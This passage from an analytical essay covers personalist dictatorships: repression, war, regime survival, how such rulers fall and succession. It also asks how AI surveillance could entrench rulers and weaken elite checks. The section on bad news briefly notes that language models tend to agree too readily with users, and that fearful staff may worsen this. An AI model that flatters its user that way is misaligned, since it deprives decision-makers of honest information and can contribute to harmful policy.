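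Some of the main findings about personalist rule come from an older method that gives each regime a single label. Geddes, Wright and Frantz's *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* sorts 280 dictatorships from 1946 to 2010 mostly by whether a party, the military, a royal family or one person controls policy, appointments and the security services. It counts Idi Amin's Uganda as personalist, although Amin was a general, because he shut most of the military out of decisions.

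### Repression and war

Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues find in *Personalization of power and repression in dictatorships* that repression increases as a dictator gains personal power. Part of this link may come from how personal power is measured, since jailing or killing rival officers counts as evidence of it and is also a form of repression. A plausible reason for the rest is that a ruler who has picked his own commanders has less reason to worry that they will refuse to shoot protesters. Their obedience is rarely tested in this way, since mass uprisings occur in less than 4 percent of years under autocratic rule, according to *Personalization of power and mass uprisings in dictatorships*.

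The best-known research on war, the political scientist Jessica Weeks's *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), compares how often different kinds of dictatorship start military conflicts. Weeks finds that civilian regimes whose elites can hold the leader to account are no more belligerent than democracies, while personalist rulers start more conflicts. She argues that this is because nobody can reliably restrain or remove them, and because people who reach such positions tend to be unusually willing to use force.

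Military juntas also start more conflicts than civilian regimes with a strong elite, although their leaders have to answer to other officers. Weeks attributes this to officers being less sceptical of force than civilians. Researchers dispute how large the difference is, because it can disappear when they account for territorial rivalries. Still, allies who can restrain a ruler will prevent a war only if they think it is a bad idea.

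A ruling elite that can remove a dictator may punish him for losing a war. Argentina's junta seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and surrendered to Britain in June, and within days the other generals forced out the president, Leopoldo Galtieri. Saddam Hussein invaded Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990. He gained almost nothing from the first war and lost the second badly, but he stayed in power until the American invasion of 2003.

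Personalist rulers may also start wars because they fear losing office. Geddes and colleagues find that 69 percent of them face exile, prison or death after they fall, compared with 37 percent of leaders of dominant-party regimes. They cite several studies in which dictators who fear such punishment are more likely to start wars. If AI surveillance made a ruler feel safe from his allies, he would have less reason to start a war to stay in power, but he would also be freer to start one simply because he wanted to.

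### How long such rulers last and how they fall

Most personalist regimes don't last long. The median regime under personalist or military rule survived eight years, compared with 14 for dictatorships in general. But rulers who get through the early years can stay for decades. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz looked at dictators since 1992 who had reached age 65 and 20 years in office. The highly personalist ones ruled for an average of 36 years.

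Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Why Dictatorships Fall*, find that concentrating power in one person makes military-led regimes last longer and party-led ones fall sooner. One likely reason is that a dominant ruler can prevent a coup by other officers, the main danger to a junta, but weakens a ruling party's main strength, an organisation that can outlive its leader. A ruler who used AI to break his own party could therefore make himself safer but his regime weaker.

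Among personalist rulers who lasted at least twenty years, 40 percent died in office, 20 percent fell to protests and 13 percent to civil wars. Geddes and colleagues' data for 1946–2010 show how much the endings differ by type of regime.

| | Party | Military | Personalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regimes that ended through a coup, uprising, rebellion or invasion | Over 60% | Under 50% | Over 80% |
| Leaders who avoided exile, prison and death when a new dictatorship followed | 36% | 37% | 16% |
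| Leaders who avoided them when democracy followed | 80% | 63% | 36% |

Personalist regimes usually fell violently, although a forced ending, such as a coup, can be bloodless. Across all dictatorships, fewer than one in five forced endings led to democracy, compared with nearly three quarters of unforced endings. Personalist regimes were the least likely of the three types to become democracies. Their odds have improved since 1990, with about half of those that fell giving way to democracy, compared with two thirds of party regimes.

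A personalist leader rarely negotiates, partly because his prospects after leaving power are poor. A party boss who gives up power can often expect to live at home in peace, and his party may protect him or even win a later election. A personalist ruler has no such organisation behind him, so he holds on, and his opponents turn to force. Geddes and colleagues suggest that outsiders who want him to leave may have to offer him a safe exile.

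If AI surveillance made coups by allies rarer, more dictators would presumably stay in power until they died or until an uprising, a civil war or a foreign army removed them. A coup by allies is often the least destructive way to force a ruler out, because it can be over in a night and leave most of the state working.

### Does unchecked rule cause the harm?

Rulers may concentrate power because they already expect trouble. A president who faces an insurgency might take personal command of the army and start torturing suspects in the same month. His score and the level of repression would rise together, even if neither caused the other. A failed coup can have the same effect. Comparing a regime with its own past can't rule out such causes.

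Geddes and colleagues say their figures on how regimes end can't show why personalist regimes so rarely become democracies. Personalist rule may destroy the institutions that a democracy needs, or its leaders' refusal to negotiate may prevent a transition. Such rulers may also arise mostly in countries where democracy was already unlikely.

Under Stalin, the Soviet police executed about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938 alone. After he died in March 1953, the same party and much of the same police force remained, but the new collective leadership released more than a million prisoners within months, and mass executions did not return. Other things had changed since the 1930s, so Stalin's death can't explain the whole difference, but the speed of the change suggests that one man's power had mattered a great deal.

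Stalin's successors protected themselves first. After Khrushchev defeated the rivals who tried to remove him in 1957, he sent one of them, Molotov, to Mongolia as ambassador instead of having him shot. Ordinary people gained less protection. The collective leadership sent tanks into Hungary in 1956, and in 1962 Soviet troops fired on striking workers in Novocherkassk, killing more than twenty.

The generals of Argentina's last military regime could remove their president, and did so more than once, but an official commission later documented nearly 9,000 people who disappeared under their rule. The officers broadly agreed on the killing, so their power over one another did nothing to stop it. An elite's check on the ruler helps the public when he wants something that his allies consider too cruel, too costly or too dangerous to themselves, but it does little for people the whole elite regards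 as enemies.

### Would AI bring the ruler bad news?

Longtime personalist rulers make more mistakes partly because they surround themselves with what Kendall-Taylor and Frantz call "yes men". China had this problem during the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise the country within a few years. In 1958 local officials reported enormous harvests that didn't exist, because telling the truth could end their careers. The state took grain based on the false figures, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

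AI might have corrected those reports. Software can now estimate a harvest from satellite images without asking anyone in the province, and it can read a village clerk's original figures before his superiors alter them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a report passes through four officials, each with a 70 percent chance of passing on bad news. The ruler then hears it 24 percent of the time. If AI takes the report directly from the first official, the ruler hears it 70 percent of the time. But that official may become more afraid once he knows that the central government reads everything he writes. If his chance of reporting bad news falls to 20 percent, the ruler hears it less often than he did without AI.

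AI will help a ruler more with harvests than with decisions such as whether to invade a neighbour. Whether to invade depends on how hard the neighbour will fight and whether the ruler's own army is as good as its commanders say. A model's answer will rest partly on those commanders' reports and on training data that censorship may have distorted. The ruler's staff also choose the model and write its instructions, and they may be as frightened of him as his ministers are. Language models already tend to agree too readily with their users, and staff who fear the ruler have a strong incentive to make this worse.

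Better information would not have been enough to stop Mao. In July 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned him in a private letter that the Great Leap Forward was going badly wrong. Mao dismissed Peng and had the party hunt for others who shared his doubts, and the famine grew worse. An AI system would have had no job to protect, but Mao could have ignored its warning just as easily. Colleagues who might remove a ruler give him a reason to act on bad news even when he doesn't want to hear it.

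### When the ruler dies

Dictators' deaths usually change less than people expect. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* covers all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. A year later, 87 percent of their regimes were still in place, compared with 43 percent after other kinds of exit. Among highly personalised regimes, 22 percent collapsed, compared with 6 percent of those with strong institutions. These two percentages are based on only about ten collapses in total, so the true gap could be much larger or smaller.

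A regime can survive a ruler's death while his personal dominance disappears, as happened after Stalin. Old friendships, favours and fear of him don't pass easily to a successor, but an AI monitoring system might, because it can keep working for whoever has the passwords. Venezuela's surveillance infrastructure kept working after its change of leader.

In Boix and Svolik's worked example, nobody could form a government without a ruler who held at least 0.4 of all power. If a dictator held 0.45, of which 0.25 depended on personal ties, his heir would start with 0.20, and half of the allies could remove him. If AI had replaced most of those ties, so that only 0.05 was lost when the ruler died, the heir would start with 0.40 and be safe from the first day. The succession would no longer give the allies what has often been their best chance to recover their power.

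The ruler has to give the heir access to the surveillance system, and he may not dare to while he is alive. Most dictators avoid naming a successor because the successor can gather supporters and push them out early. An heir who could already read every minister's messages would be more dangerous than one with only a title. Other allies may also object to the choice. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note that Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe because he seemed to be preparing his wife, Grace, to succeed him.

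A ruler could try to arrange for access to pass on only after his death. For instance, he might divide the master key among three trusted people so that any two could use it together. But any two could also use it while he was alive. If he required all three, any one of them could block the succession by refusing or by dying first.

Without such an arrangement, the head of the security service would probably control the system when the ruler died. Security chiefs have often mattered in successions. When Turkmenistan's president, Saparmurat Niyazov, died in 2006, the speaker of parliament should have become acting president, but the authorities opened a criminal case against him. Gurbanguly Berdimuhamedow took over instead, reportedly with the support of Akmurad Rejepov, who commanded the presidential guard. Within months, the new president dismissed Rejepov, who went to prison. In Uzbekistan,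 Shavkat Mirziyoyev became president after Islam Karimov died in 2016, and in early 2018 he removed the security chief who had served Karimov for more than twenty years.

Both new presidents removed the men who had watched the elite for their predecessors. That would be harder if the security chief had years of each candidate's private messages and could choose which to release. He might take power himself, or pick a weak president he could control. His colleagues would have good reason to act against him at once, as Beria's did in 1953, but they would have to plan this on phones he could monitor.
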